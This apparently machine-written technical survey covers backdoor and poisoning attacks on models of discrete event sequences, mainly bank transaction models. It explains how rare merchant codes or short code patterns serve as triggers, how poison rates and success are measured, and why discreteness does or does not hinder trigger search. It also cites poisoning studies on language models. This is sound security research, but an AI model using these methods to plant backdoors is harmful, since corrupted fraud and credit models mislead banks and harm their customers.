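# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on models of discrete event sequences

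## Event sequences, the models that read them, and the words for attacks on them

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the output the attacker wants. The first such attack, in 2017, was on image classifiers, and most later work has also been on images, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Event sequences have had far less attention. An event sequence is a time-ordered list of events, such as the purchases on a bank card, the clicks of a visitor to an online shop, or the entries in a server's log. Each event has a code from a fixed set and sometimes an amount or a time.

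Banks now train large neural networks on such lists. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records and tested on tasks including credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation. *TREASURE* (2025) describes Visa's payment model, which was trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) reports that Starling Bank has announced its own model for 2027. If such a model is wrong, a bank may lend to someone who will not repay or fail to block a stolen card.

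### From a list of codes to a probability

When a customer eats at a restaurant, fills up at a service station, stops at a pharmacy, eats out again and then goes to a bookshop, the bank records the sequence 5812, 5541, 5912, 5812, 5942. These numbers are merchant category codes, which sort businesses by what they mainly sell. Their meanings come from Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025). Each code describes the shop rather than the goods, so a CD bought in a bookshop's music department will normally also appear as 5942.

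Suppose the bank wants to know whether this customer is about to leave. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors Within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, the work closest to the subject, lay out the typical model in three parts. It begins with an embedding table, which has one row of numbers (128 of them in their models) for every code in the vocabulary. A code is only an address in this table: both restaurant visits fetch the same row. The row is the code's embedding. An encoder then turns the five rows into a single vector that stands for the whole history. The encoder may be a recurrent network, which works through the list in order and carries a running summary, or a convolutional network, which picks up short local patterns, or a Transformer, in which every event can draw on every other. Last comes an output layer, which converts the vector into probabilities.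 With $c_1,\dots,c_n$ for the codes and $E$ for the table,

$$e_i = E[c_i], \qquad h = \mathrm{Enc}(e_1,\dots,e_n), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers in the output layer and softmax is the function that makes the results positive and sum to one. For this customer $p$ might come out as 0.7 for staying and 0.3 for leaving.

The vocabularies are small. There are about a thousand merchant category codes, and the three datasets that Ermilova and colleagues used contain between 202 and 394 of them.

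Training sets the numbers in the table, the encoder and the output layer, which start out mostly random. The bank knows what past customers did, so for each of them it can compute a loss, a figure that is large when the model gave the true outcome a low probability. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each number in the model, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The training program moves each number a small step against its slope, then repeats this with other customers many thousands of times.

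In a classifier like this one, a row of the embedding table receives a gradient only from histories that contain its code. The row for a rare code therefore depends on a few customers, and whoever controls their histories largely controls the row. The numbers in a row have gradients, but the code itself does not, because no code lies between 5541 and 5542. This is the first difficulty in optimising a trigger.

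Current bank models keep this basic structure but represent each event in more detail. PRAGMA splits an event into several tokens. The merchant code becomes one token, the amount becomes one of a set of percentile buckets, and free text becomes word fragments. The vocabulary has about 28,000 tokens for values and about 60 for field names. One encoder compresses each event into a vector, and a second processes the sequence of vectors. Burakov's EventGPT, which uses about eight tokens per event, has the same two stages and a third that predicts the next event. These models have more layers between the merchant code and the final probability, but the first step is still a lookup in a finite table. Ermilova and colleagues attacked simpler models (their recurrent network had a single layer), so their figures may not carry over to a network with up to a billion parameters.

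### Four differences from text

Sequence models for banking and the attacks on them both borrow heavily from language processing. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) lists four ways a purchase history differs from a sentence.

Neighbouring events are only loosely linked. No rule like grammar determines whether a pharmacy purchase can follow one at a petrol station, so an inserted purchase does not stand out the way a stray word does. But the sequences still have some regularity that a defender can use. Without any labelled examples, EventGPT could rank customers by how likely they were to make a certain kind of transaction for the first time in the next month. It scored between 0.79 and 0.92 ROC-AUC on five such tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

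The attacker can usually only append events to the end of a sequence. A cardholder, for example, can buy something today but cannot add a purchase dated last March. This restriction does not apply to someone who can edit the bank's stored training data, who can insert events anywhere.

Event sequences have no developed notion of a synonym. An attacker who replaces "film" with "movie" in a review can be fairly confident that the meaning is unchanged, and researchers have ways to measure whether it is. For purchases, the closest equivalent to a list of synonyms may be the column of similar merchants in Visa's manual, which lists bakeries, bars and fast food for restaurants, and hairdressers and some medical services for wig shops. These are similarities between businesses, and a customer who swaps one for another may no longer be the same credit risk.

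Each event mixes discrete and continuous fields, such as a code, an amount, a time and perhaps a place. To test whether an attacker would have to spend a lot, Fursov and colleagues appended one purchase to each history and varied the cap on its amount from 300 to 100,000. They found that the attack's success did not really depend on the cap, and concluded that their model took most of its information from the code. Their figures suggest a modest effect, although cheap purchases still worked well enough. With caps of 1,000 or less, between 9% and 20% of predictions withstood the attack, and with caps of 3,000 or more, between 1% and 5% did. Models like PRAGMA use many more fields and may weigh codes and amounts differently.

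The list was written for card transactions and fits other event sequences unevenly. In a clickstream, the code is a page or a button. Clicks cost nothing, so a visitor can produce long runs of them, but still only at the end of the session. PRAGMA combines payments and navigation inside Revolut's app in one history. In a system log, the code is usually a message type, written by a program. Neighbouring entries are often tightly linked because the same routine emits the same messages in the same order, so an odd event is easier to notice in a log than in a card history. An outsider can add an entry only by doing something that makes the software record it.

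### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and evasion

Poisoning is the broadest of these terms. It covers any attack that changes a model's behaviour by altering its training data or training process, with or without a trigger. One example uses insurance claims, which are tables rather than sequences. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports a 2025 study by Kure and colleagues in which randomly flipping 5% of the training labels cut the share of frauds a detector caught from 88% to 47%. Such damage affects the model's performance in general, so a bank that monitors its error rates will see it.

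A backdoor is a form of poisoning meant to change a model's behaviour only when the input meets a certain condition. In their simplest attack, Ermilova and colleagues added a very rare merchant code to 10% of the training histories and reversed the labels of those histories. The trained model then tended to reverse its answer for any history ending in that code. Its behaviour for customers without the code was supposed to stay the same, so routine monitoring would find nothing wrong.

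The trigger is whatever activates the backdoor, in this case the rare code. In the bookshop customer's history it might be 5698, the code for wig and toupee stores. A trigger can also be a short run of codes, or a condition that the input's content meets. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study of a decision-making model, points out that an innocent user can meet such a condition by accident and activate the backdoor. An innocent customer could also activate a rare-code trigger, for example by buying a wig.

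An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. Fursov and colleagues did this by appending purchases to the input. They chose the purchases using a surrogate model, which an attacker trains to stand in for the victim's model, and trained theirs on a separate 35% of the data. On one dataset, adding two purchases changed the predicted age band of three quarters of the clients. On credit-default data, the same method changed only 27% of predictions with six purchases, so the often-repeated finding that a couple of transactions is enough depends on the task.

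An evasion attacker has to find a weakness that the model already has, and usually has to search again for each input. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can use one trigger for every input, but has to act both during training and when the model is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

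Poisoning attacks are also classified by whether the attacker changes the labels. Dirty-label poisoning changes them, as in both poisoning examples above, while clean-label poisoning changes only the inputs and leaves the labels correct. Clean-label poisoning is more realistic when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. For example, people can submit files to a malware database, but antivirus software labels them. In banking, the label is often a later outcome, such as whether the customer repaid. A customer who wants to poison a credit model by changing that label would have to alter records that someone else keeps, or actually default on the loan.

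### The objective behind a backdoor

The aim of a backdoor fits in one formula. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write it for tables, and it carries over to sequences without change. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, $L$ the loss, $T$ the operation that puts the trigger into an input, and $y^*$ the output that the attacker wants. Of $n$ training examples, $m$ are poisoned. Training on the mixture looks for

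$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[\; \sum_{i=1}^{n-m} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\, y^*\big) \right].$$

The first sum trains the model to predict correctly on clean examples. The second trains it to output $y^*$ on poisoned examples, which contain the trigger. If the trigger is an appended code, $T$ turns (5812, 5541, 5912, 5812, 5942) into (5812, 5541, 5912, 5812, 5942, 5698).

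If the trigger is a code that rarely occurs elsewhere, the two sums barely conflict. Training can make the second sum small by adjusting that code's row of the embedding table, leaving nearly all the other parameters to fit the first. A common code would make the sums conflict, because it also appears in clean examples with unaltered labels.

In the simplest version of the attack, the victim minimises this expression. The bank runs its usual training program on data it believes is ordinary, but the attacker has added the second sum by tampering with that data.

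### Three levels of access

How much an attacker can do depends on which part of the process they control. Tajalli and colleagues distinguish poisoning of the data, the training code and the finished model. These categories correspond closely to control of the training data, source code and model in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy.

At the lowest level, the attacker can only inject data. Every cardholder does this on a small scale, because each purchase becomes part of a history and banks retrain on recent histories. An employee with write access to the data store, or a firm that supplies data to the bank, could inject data in bulk and might also change labels. A poison rate of 10% in a training set the size of Revolut's would mean 2.6 million histories, too many for anyone to poison using only their own accounts.

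An attacker who controls the training run can do far more than one who can only tamper with the data. A bank that hands training to a cloud service or a contractor lets that party choose which parameters change, add terms to the loss, and alter the structure of the network. The better-hidden attacks of Ermilova and colleagues need this control, although the word "poisoning" in their title might suggest tampered data alone. One of them updates only the embedding rows of two rare codes, and another adds output layers. Federated learning, in which several banks train a common model without pooling their data, gives each participant a share of the same control. Zeng and colleagues stress that the central server cannot inspect the data behind the updates it receives.

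At the highest level, the attacker supplies the finished model or replaces the one in service. *Hidden Risks of Jev* considers such an attacker, who controls everything that goes into a released checkpoint (a file of trained parameters). Its illustration is a backdoored decision about whether to send a transaction to fraud review, but its experiments were on customer-support routing, subscription cancellations and the severity of reported issues. The input is a described state plus a question, not a list of event codes.

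Attackers currently seem to have few opportunities to spread a backdoored event-sequence model through public downloads. Burakov observes that Revolut, Nubank, Visa and Starling have released no checkpoints, and that another bank could do little with one because each company uses its own system of event names as the vocabulary. EventGPT's weights are public, but they fit the coding of one research dataset. The argument is weaker for a model that reads only merchant category codes, which are an international standard. It does not apply to a vendor who trains on the bank's own data, or to an insider who swaps one file for another.

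An attack that succeeds with control of the training run is no evidence that a cardholder could do the same by shopping.

### Poison rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Three figures describe most experiments. The poison rate is $m/n$, the share of training examples that the attacker controls. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the output the attacker wants,

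$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta^*}(T(x_j)) = y^*\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of triggered inputs and the bracket counts 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the poisoned model classifies correctly, and it means something only beside the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

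The success rate also needs a baseline, which can be high for event sequences because it is hard to predict what people will do from their purchases. On the customer-departure data of Ermilova and colleagues, where the two outcomes were about equally common, the best clean model was right 64% of the time, so it mislabeled 36% of customers with no attacker involved. If an attacker wants to reverse the label, a success rate of 40% on such data would be barely above the baseline, whereas on an image task with 99% clean accuracy it would be a serious breach.

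Clean accuracy measures how many customers a model gets right but not which ones, so two models that both score 64% can disagree about many individual customers. A bank that compares a new model's answers with the old one's, customer by customer, would notice the disagreements. Concealment measures how closely the poisoned model's outputs agree with a clean model's on inputs without the trigger.

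## Why discreteness makes trigger design hard, premise by premise

The formula for a backdoor includes a fixed trigger $T$, which the attacker has to choose. Ermilova and colleagues write that attacks on event sequences are hard to design "due to the discrete nature of the data". They say little about why, and choosing the trigger for their own simplest attack took almost no work, because they used the two codes that occurred least often. Tajalli and colleagues make the milder claim that optimising a trigger for tables is harder, "though not impossible".

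Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. No change to an event code is small. The code stays as it is or becomes another code.
2. Gradients exist for embeddings but not for tokens.
3. The number of possible triggers grows as the vocabulary size to the power of the trigger's length.
4. Poison acts only through retraining, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem wrapped around another.
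5. Only some sequences are valid, and fewer still are plausible.

Each of these premises is at least partly true, but they do not all apply to the same attacks, and the difficulty with retraining also arises for images.

### No change is small

An attacker can make the trigger for an image classifier as faint as they like. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and adding 2 to some scattered pixels doesn't visibly change the picture. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that how faint a constant trigger can be and still succeed depends on where the clean data lie. If they fill only part of the space, like a sheet of paper in a room, a trigger that points away from the sheet can be arbitrarily small, because no clean examples lie in that direction to conflict with it.

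A merchant code cannot be changed slightly. If each code is a list of 344 numbers, with a single 1 and the rest 0, the distance between any two different codes is $\sqrt{2}$, whether a restaurant becomes a bar or a wig shop. A small change is usually defined as anything within a fixed radius of the original, but here any such radius includes either no replacements or all of them. *AdvCat* (2022), which presents a method for testing models with categorical inputs, criticises earlier robustness tests on this ground.

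An attacker can instead count the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. Fursov and colleagues score attacks this way and call an attack perfect if it needs only one change. Limiting the count limits how much the attacker changes, but the count cannot rank one replacement above another. Distances between embeddings could rank them, but those distances reflect whatever helped the model with its task, and a fraud analyst might see no similarity between two codes whose embeddings are close.

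Losing faint triggers may not matter much for a backdoor in purchase data. Image attackers want them because somebody may look at the picture. Few people read through a customer's purchases, and one extra event is easy to overlook in a history of 89, the median length in the customer-churn data of Ermilova and colleagues. The lack of small changes is a more serious problem for the attacker's methods, since gradients are reliable only for small steps.

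### Gradients stop at the embedding table

Gradients exist for the rows of the embedding table but not for the codes that select them. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem when they tried to recover triggers from suspect language models.

The gradient at the embedding still gives a hint about which token to try. Fursov and colleagues moved a token's embedding a step in the direction that helped the attack, then rounded to the nearest row of the table. Another approach estimates the effect of each possible swap with a straight line. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss at the embedding of token $a$, replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by roughly

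$$\Delta L \approx \big(E[b]-E[a]\big)^{\top} g .$$

This estimate comes from HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text models, and is appealing because one gradient calculation scores the whole vocabulary. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to poison a model's written reasoning, so that rivals who train on the text get a worse model.

A toy example shows how both approaches can mislead. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with embedding $(0,0)$ and B with embedding $(1,0)$, and the attacker's loss at a point $(x,y)$ is $(x-0.4)^2+y^2$. The trigger is currently A, with a loss of 0.16. The loss is zero at $(0.4,0)$, but no token has that embedding. The nearest token is A, at a distance of 0.4 against 0.6 for B, so rounding returns the trigger to A.

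The straight-line estimate does worse. The gradient at A is $(-0.8,0)$ and the step from A to B is $(1,0)$, so the predicted change in loss is $-0.8$. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The loss actually rises by 0.20, to 0.36, because the estimate leaves out the curvature, which adds exactly 1 over this distance. An attacker modifying an image could take a shorter step, but one swapping tokens has to go all the way from A to B. For a step of 0.1 towards B, the predicted fall is 0.08 and the actual fall is 0.07.

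In this example, rounding did no harm because the loss rises equally fast in every direction from its minimum, so the nearest token, A, is also the better one. If the loss rose faster in some directions than in others, the nearest token could be a poor choice. The weakness of relaxations is that they can find a blend with very low loss that corresponds to no event. Here, a blend of 60% A and 40% B would sit exactly on the minimum.

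Evidence from tabular data suggests that rounding often achieves little. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2021 team tried treating categories as continuous numbers and projecting the results back, saw no improvement, and left the categories alone. The 2025 attack instead uses the trained regression's weights to switch each poison row to the categories that push its prediction furthest off. With the victim's settings chosen in the usual way, this raised the model's error by 1% to 9% more than poisoning the numbers alone. The attack aimed to cause general damage and used no trigger, but it shows that an attacker can make some use of categories without a gradient for them.

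An attacker can also guard against bad estimates by calculating the real loss for the most promising tokens. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used the straight-line formula only to shortlist 50 tokens, then calculated the real loss for each. With 344 codes, an attacker can skip the shortlist and try them all. One of Fursov and colleagues' attacks used no gradients. It drew 100 candidate sequences from a model of typical transactions and kept the most damaging. The missing gradient is therefore a much bigger handicap against a language model with 30,522 tokens, the vocabulary size that Shen and colleagues describe, than against a model of merchant codes.

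### Event times are continuous until two events change places

An attacker can make small changes to event times, such as moving an event by a second, but even these can have an abrupt effect because they can alter the order of events. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, about models that predict both when the next event will occur and what kind it will be.

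Chakraborty and colleagues measure times from the first event and compare two sequences position by position. They add up the differences in minutes, plus a penalty $\rho$ for each position where the kind of event differs. Suppose a sequence has a restaurant visit at minute 0, a petrol purchase at minute 10 and a pharmacy visit at minute 12. Delaying every event by a day gives a distance of zero, and delaying only the petrol purchase by one minute gives a distance of 1. Delaying the petrol purchase by three minutes puts it after the pharmacy visit, and the distance becomes $3+2\rho$. This swap changes the model's second input from petrol to pharmacy, so its internal state jumps, and the slope of the loss just before the jump gives no information about the loss just after it.

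A faint pixel pattern causes no such jump, because changing a pixel's brightness doesn't move it. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided the problem by first choosing a new order of events, then adjusting the times without changing that order. They compared this with a standard attack from image research, keeping the distances from the original sequences about equal and giving both attacks full access to the model. On health data, the model correctly predicted the kind of the next event 63.7% of the time without an attack, 63.6% under the image method and 42.6% under theirs. On shopping data from Taobao, the image method lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 18.4%, and theirs lowered it to 9.2%.

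Reordering is thus a real obstacle for some data and a modest one for other data. But these were evasion attacks, and none of the four datasets had more than 17 event types. The attacks also require the attacker to rewrite the times of past events, which a cardholder cannot do. The models of Ermilova and colleagues do not take event times as input.

A small change in an amount can also change its token. Revolut's PRAGMA groups amounts into percentile buckets, so one extra cent usually leaves the token the same, but at the edge of a bucket it produces a different one.

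### The search grows with the length of the trigger

The customer-departure data contain 344 different codes, so an attacker can choose from 344 single-code triggers. If order matters and codes can repeat, there are $344^2 = 118{,}336$ two-code triggers, about 40.7 million three-code triggers, and about 14 billion four-code triggers. With the language model's 30,522 tokens, there are about 932 million two-token triggers.

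*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes the choice of which categories to change as an NP-hard knapsack problem, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This matters to an attacker who may alter dozens of fields at once, but it matters little for a trigger of one or two codes, because the problem stays small.

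Smarter search can also be slow. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) reports that a graph-search algorithm needed between 1 and 10 seconds to find one adversarial example. The examples were meant for training a more robust model, and a single pass over 100,000 of them would have taken between 28 hours and 12 days. A backdoor attacker would need to spend similar search time at most once, rather than on every input as an evasion attacker does.

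Attackers can also build a trigger one code at a time. Choosing the best first code and then the best second one takes 688 trials instead of 118,336, but it can miss two codes that work only as a pair.

### Poison acts only through retraining

An evasion attacker can feed a changed input to a model and see what happens. Someone who poisons training data has to predict what the victim's model will become after training on it. Wallace and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem. In slightly different notation,

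$$\min_{P}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_{\text{adv}};\,\theta^*(P)\big)
\quad\text{with}\quad
\theta^*(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{clean}}\cup P;\,\theta\big).$$

Here $P$ is the set of poison examples and $D_{\text{clean}}$ is the rest of the training data. $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a set of examples, such as histories that end in the trigger, on which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model gives that answer. The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training, and the outer one is the attacker's choice of poison. In the basic procedure, described in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker trains a model on the poison, uses the result to improve the poison, and trains again. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes other poisoning methods as shortcuts for solving the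 same problem.

Wallace and colleagues took such a shortcut. They replaced the whole of the victim's training with one gradient step,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_t} L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{clean}}\cup P;\,\theta_t\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and calculated how the attacker's loss at $\theta_{t+1}$ depended on the poison. They did not know the victim's parameters, so they averaged over several surrogate models that had started from different random numbers and stopped training at different times. With images they could then have nudged the pixels of the poison directly. Because their data were text, they had to go back to swapping tokens.

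In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used a different shortcut to make language models learn a secret response. They looked for poison that would move the parameters in the same direction as training on the secret itself. Because tokens are discrete, this search is an integer program, an optimisation over whole numbers. They considered it intractable at that size, so they solved it approximately with a relaxation.

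The bilevel problem is hard even without discreteness. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studied one of the simplest classifiers, with continuous features. The victim's training has exactly one solution, described by a set of equations. Proving an attack optimal was still difficult, although the reformulation gave much tighter bounds on how good an attack could be.

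Categorical features make the problem even harder. When Guedes-Ayala and colleagues gave their problem to a commercial solver, it could find the optimum only with at most two features of each type and a single poison row.

But an attacker doesn't need a proof. Costa and colleagues used local search to find attacks that worsened predictions on most of their eight datasets, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues got good results with their rule for switching categories. Discreteness removes the gradient that would guide such a search, which is a bigger problem when every trial involves retraining.

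### Only some sequences are valid or plausible

Validity is easy to satisfy with merchant codes. Each event needs exactly one code from the list, so an attacker must avoid errors such as marking two categories at once, which Tajalli and colleagues note would stand out. Validity is harder to satisfy with text. Bouaziz and colleagues found that random token sequences often changed when converted to text and back, so they had to put their secret prompts through this conversion before using them. A merchant code that forms a single token doesn't change this way, though the free-text fields of a model like PRAGMA might.

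Plausibility is harder to achieve. The optimised poison of Bouaziz and colleagues was a jumble of word fragments, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier rated every piece of it low quality. An odd purchase is less conspicuous than an odd word, but one version of the attack by Fursov and colleagues still accepted a replacement only if a model of normal transactions gave the result a high enough probability.

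This restriction can also help the attacker by shrinking the search. According to *AdvCat*, earlier methods used knowledge of a particular field to search faster, but they work only in that field. If 50 of the 344 codes would look normal at the end of a history, there are 2,500 pairs to try instead of 118,336. But there may be no good trigger among those pairs, and the rare codes that make the easiest triggers are also the ones a check for unusual events would find first.

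### Dirty-label poison needs no search

The argument assumes that an attacker must discover an effective trigger. With dirty-label poisoning, the attacker can pick almost any code, attach the desired label to histories that contain it, and rely on training to link the two. Because the victim's training objective then includes the attacker's, the attacker doesn't need to solve the outer problem. Simple rare-code triggers have worked on event sequences, though not on every model.

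Wallace and colleagues compared poison that contains the trigger with poison that doesn't, using text. They added 50 poison examples to a training set of about 67,000 for a model that judges whether a film review is positive. When the poison contained the trigger phrase, the attack success rate was 100% for each of three phrases. To hide the trigger from anyone who searched the data for it, they optimised the poison so that it shared no token with the phrase. The success rate was then 49% for the title of a James Bond film. Five years later, Bouaziz and colleagues also found that inserting the secret directly was the most effective method, this time in the pre-training of language models, but the indirect poison still worked when it made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

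Theory helps explain why an unoptimised trigger can be enough. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analysed an attack that adds a fixed pattern to some examples of one class and flips their labels. The attack worked best when the pattern lay along a direction in which the clean data varied least, because the model had little other information there to outweigh it. Wang and colleagues (2023) reached the related conclusion that the best direction for a trigger of a given size is the one in which clean data thin out fastest.

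These results extend to merchant codes only by analogy, since Flynn and colleagues assumed bell-shaped continuous data and tested on images, but the analogy is a natural one. If each code is recorded as present (1) or absent (0) in a history, a code found in half of all histories has a variance of 0.25, and one found in a thousandth of them has a variance of about 0.001. If codes occurred independently, the direction of least variance would be the rarest code, which an attacker could find by counting.

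### Small vocabularies permit exhaustive search

Even an attacker who wants the best possible trigger may be able to try every candidate. How long that takes depends on whether the model stays fixed. Suppose a model scores 10,000 histories a second, the attacker tests each trigger on 100 histories, and training a new model takes one minute. These are round figures for a small network, and the table omits the scoring time after each retraining.

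| Codes in the trigger | Candidates | Fixed model | Retraining for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 344 | 3 seconds | 6 hours |
| 2 | 118,336 | 20 minutes | 82 days |
| 3 | 40.7 million | 5 days | 77 years |

For a fixed model, exhaustive search removes most of the difficulty for combinations of up to two codes, and arguably three. An evasion attacker with a good surrogate model could use it to find codes that push many customers' predictions in the same direction. An attacker designing poison can search only single codes this way, unless they have many computers or a way to avoid training a model for each candidate.

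The objection weakens as vocabularies grow. PRAGMA has about 28,000 value tokens, and testing every pair at the same speed would take three months. An attacker who tested only pairs of the roughly one thousand merchant codes could finish in under three hours at that speed, but a model of PRAGMA's size would run much more slowly.

### A discrete trigger repeats exactly

In one respect discreteness makes a backdoor easier. A trigger in an image has a strength, and its strength in use can differ from its strength in training. Flynn and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a stop sign, whose size is limited in the street but not in the training data. For one common loss function, the model's sensitivity to the trigger, $h$, depends on the training strength $\alpha$ approximately as

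$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the direction of the trigger and the share of poison. Sensitivity rises at first, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. Beyond the peak, the poison examples are so easy to classify that the model needs to give the trigger very little weight. An attacker who makes the trigger too strong in training therefore weakens the attack. Flynn and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in an image network with a poison rate of 5%.

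A merchant code used as a trigger has no intensity to tune, and it can't be distorted by lighting or camera angle as a trigger in a photograph can. Code 5698 fetches the same row of the embedding table during training and in use. The encoder's final output still varies because the surrounding events differ, as do the amounts and times in models that read them. Exact repetition also helps a defender who suspects a particular code, since one database query finds every history that contains it.

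### Which attacks discreteness really hampers

Discreteness is a minor obstacle to an attacker who can change labels and is willing to use a rare code as the trigger. The hard part for this attacker is getting access to the training data and labels.

Discreteness hinders evasion more than backdoor attacks, because an evasion attacker can't change an event by a small amount or rely on gradients. However, evasion doesn't require retraining the model, and when the vocabulary has only a few hundred codes, the attacker can find short changes by trial and error.

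Trigger design is hardest for attackers who must leave the labels correct or keep the trigger out of the poisoned data. They cannot rely on ordinary training to link the trigger to the wrong answer, so they have to work out how other events will shift the model's parameters. This requires approximating the effect of retraining, with no gradient for the tokens. Attackers who use only common codes, so that nothing in the data looks rare, also face a larger search, because their trigger may need to combine several codes. Defenders face part of the same difficulty when they search for an unknown trigger.

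## Triggers chosen by hand: rare codes, short patterns and position

Ermilova and colleagues chose their triggers by counting codes or drawing them at random, without optimisation. Their experiments first appeared in 2023, and a revised version appeared in a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 2024. For two of their four attacks, the attacker only needs to be able to edit training histories and labels.

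### One trigger for each answer

Both data-level attacks alter a randomly chosen tenth of the training histories. For the rare-code attack, Ermilova and colleagues took the two least frequent codes, A and B, and assigned one to each class. In the churn data, where the model predicts whether a customer will leave, they added A to the end of each selected history of a customer who stayed and changed the label to "left". For selected customers who left, they added B and changed the label to "stayed". The pattern attack is the same except that A and B are each a pair of codes drawn at random from the vocabulary.

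The network can learn to give one fixed answer for each trigger, because in the poisoned examples A always comes with "left" and B with "stayed". It doesn't have to work out the correct label and then reverse it, although Ermilova and colleagues describe the goal as flipping the correct label. A single trigger that reversed the correct label would be much harder to learn. If a model that is right about 64% of customers reversed every answer, it would produce the wrong label for only 64% of them, because its mistakes on the other 36% would become correct.

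Using a separate trigger for each decision also helps an attacker, who can append the code for the decision they want without knowing what the model would otherwise have predicted.

### Three bank datasets and four small networks

The three tasks are to predict whether a client will leave the bank, which of two age classes the client belongs to, and whether the client is married. The churn data come from Rosbank and the age data from Sber, both Russian banks. Both datasets are standard test sets. According to *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024), the Sber clients fall evenly into four age groups. Ermilova and colleagues kept nearly all of the 30,000 clients, so they presumably merged the four groups into two.

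They dropped clients with fewer than ten transactions, kept only the most recent purchases in long histories, and balanced each dataset to have equal numbers of 0 and 1 labels.

| Dataset | Histories | Different codes | Median length | Accuracy of clean models | Flipped-label score if the model ignores the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 3,890 | 344 | 89 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.36–0.45 |
| Age | 29,862 | 202 | 863 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.36–0.42 |
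| Marital status | 721,580 | 394 | 70 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.37–0.38 |

They attacked four networks. The first was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, which passed its final state to the output layer. The second was the same LSTM with attention, a mechanism that also uses the earlier states. The third was a convolutional network with 18 filters covering between 2 and 19 consecutive purchases, and it kept only the strongest response of each filter. The fourth was a Transformer encoder, which also kept only maximum values across the history. They ran every experiment five times.

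### Reading a score against flipped labels

To measure success, Ermilova and colleagues appended the matching trigger to every test history and calculated the model's accuracy against flipped labels, so a perfect backdoor scores 1.

Like the attack success rate, this score needs a baseline. With two classes, a prediction that is wrong against the true label is right against the flipped one. If a model has accuracy $a$ and takes no notice of the trigger, its flipped-label accuracy is therefore

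$$F_{\text{ignored}} = 1-a .$$

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the same baseline for a simple classifier trained on bell-shaped data without poison, provided the trigger is unrelated to the feature that separates the classes. If it is related, the trigger already affects a clean model's output. For example, a purchase at a debt-collection agency might be a real sign of credit risk. The safest baseline is therefore a clean model's score on the same triggered histories.

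Intermediate scores are ambiguous because they average over two triggers. For a churn model with accuracy 0.64 and equally many mistakes in each class, the score is $(1+0.36)/2 = 0.68$ if trigger A works perfectly and trigger B does nothing. If both triggers push the model to the same answer, the score is 0.50, because half of the flipped labels match that answer. Random guessing would also score 0.50, but here every triggered customer receives the answer that one of the triggers is meant to produce. Reporting separate success rates for A and B would remove the ambiguity.

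### Which models resisted

Most of the poisoned models were about as accurate on clean histories as separately trained clean models. The success of the backdoors varied much more. On the churn and age data, it depended heavily on the dataset and the network. In some runs the backdoor did not work at all, most often with the Transformer on churn and the convolutional network on both churn and age. The random pairs gave steadier results on average than the single rare codes.

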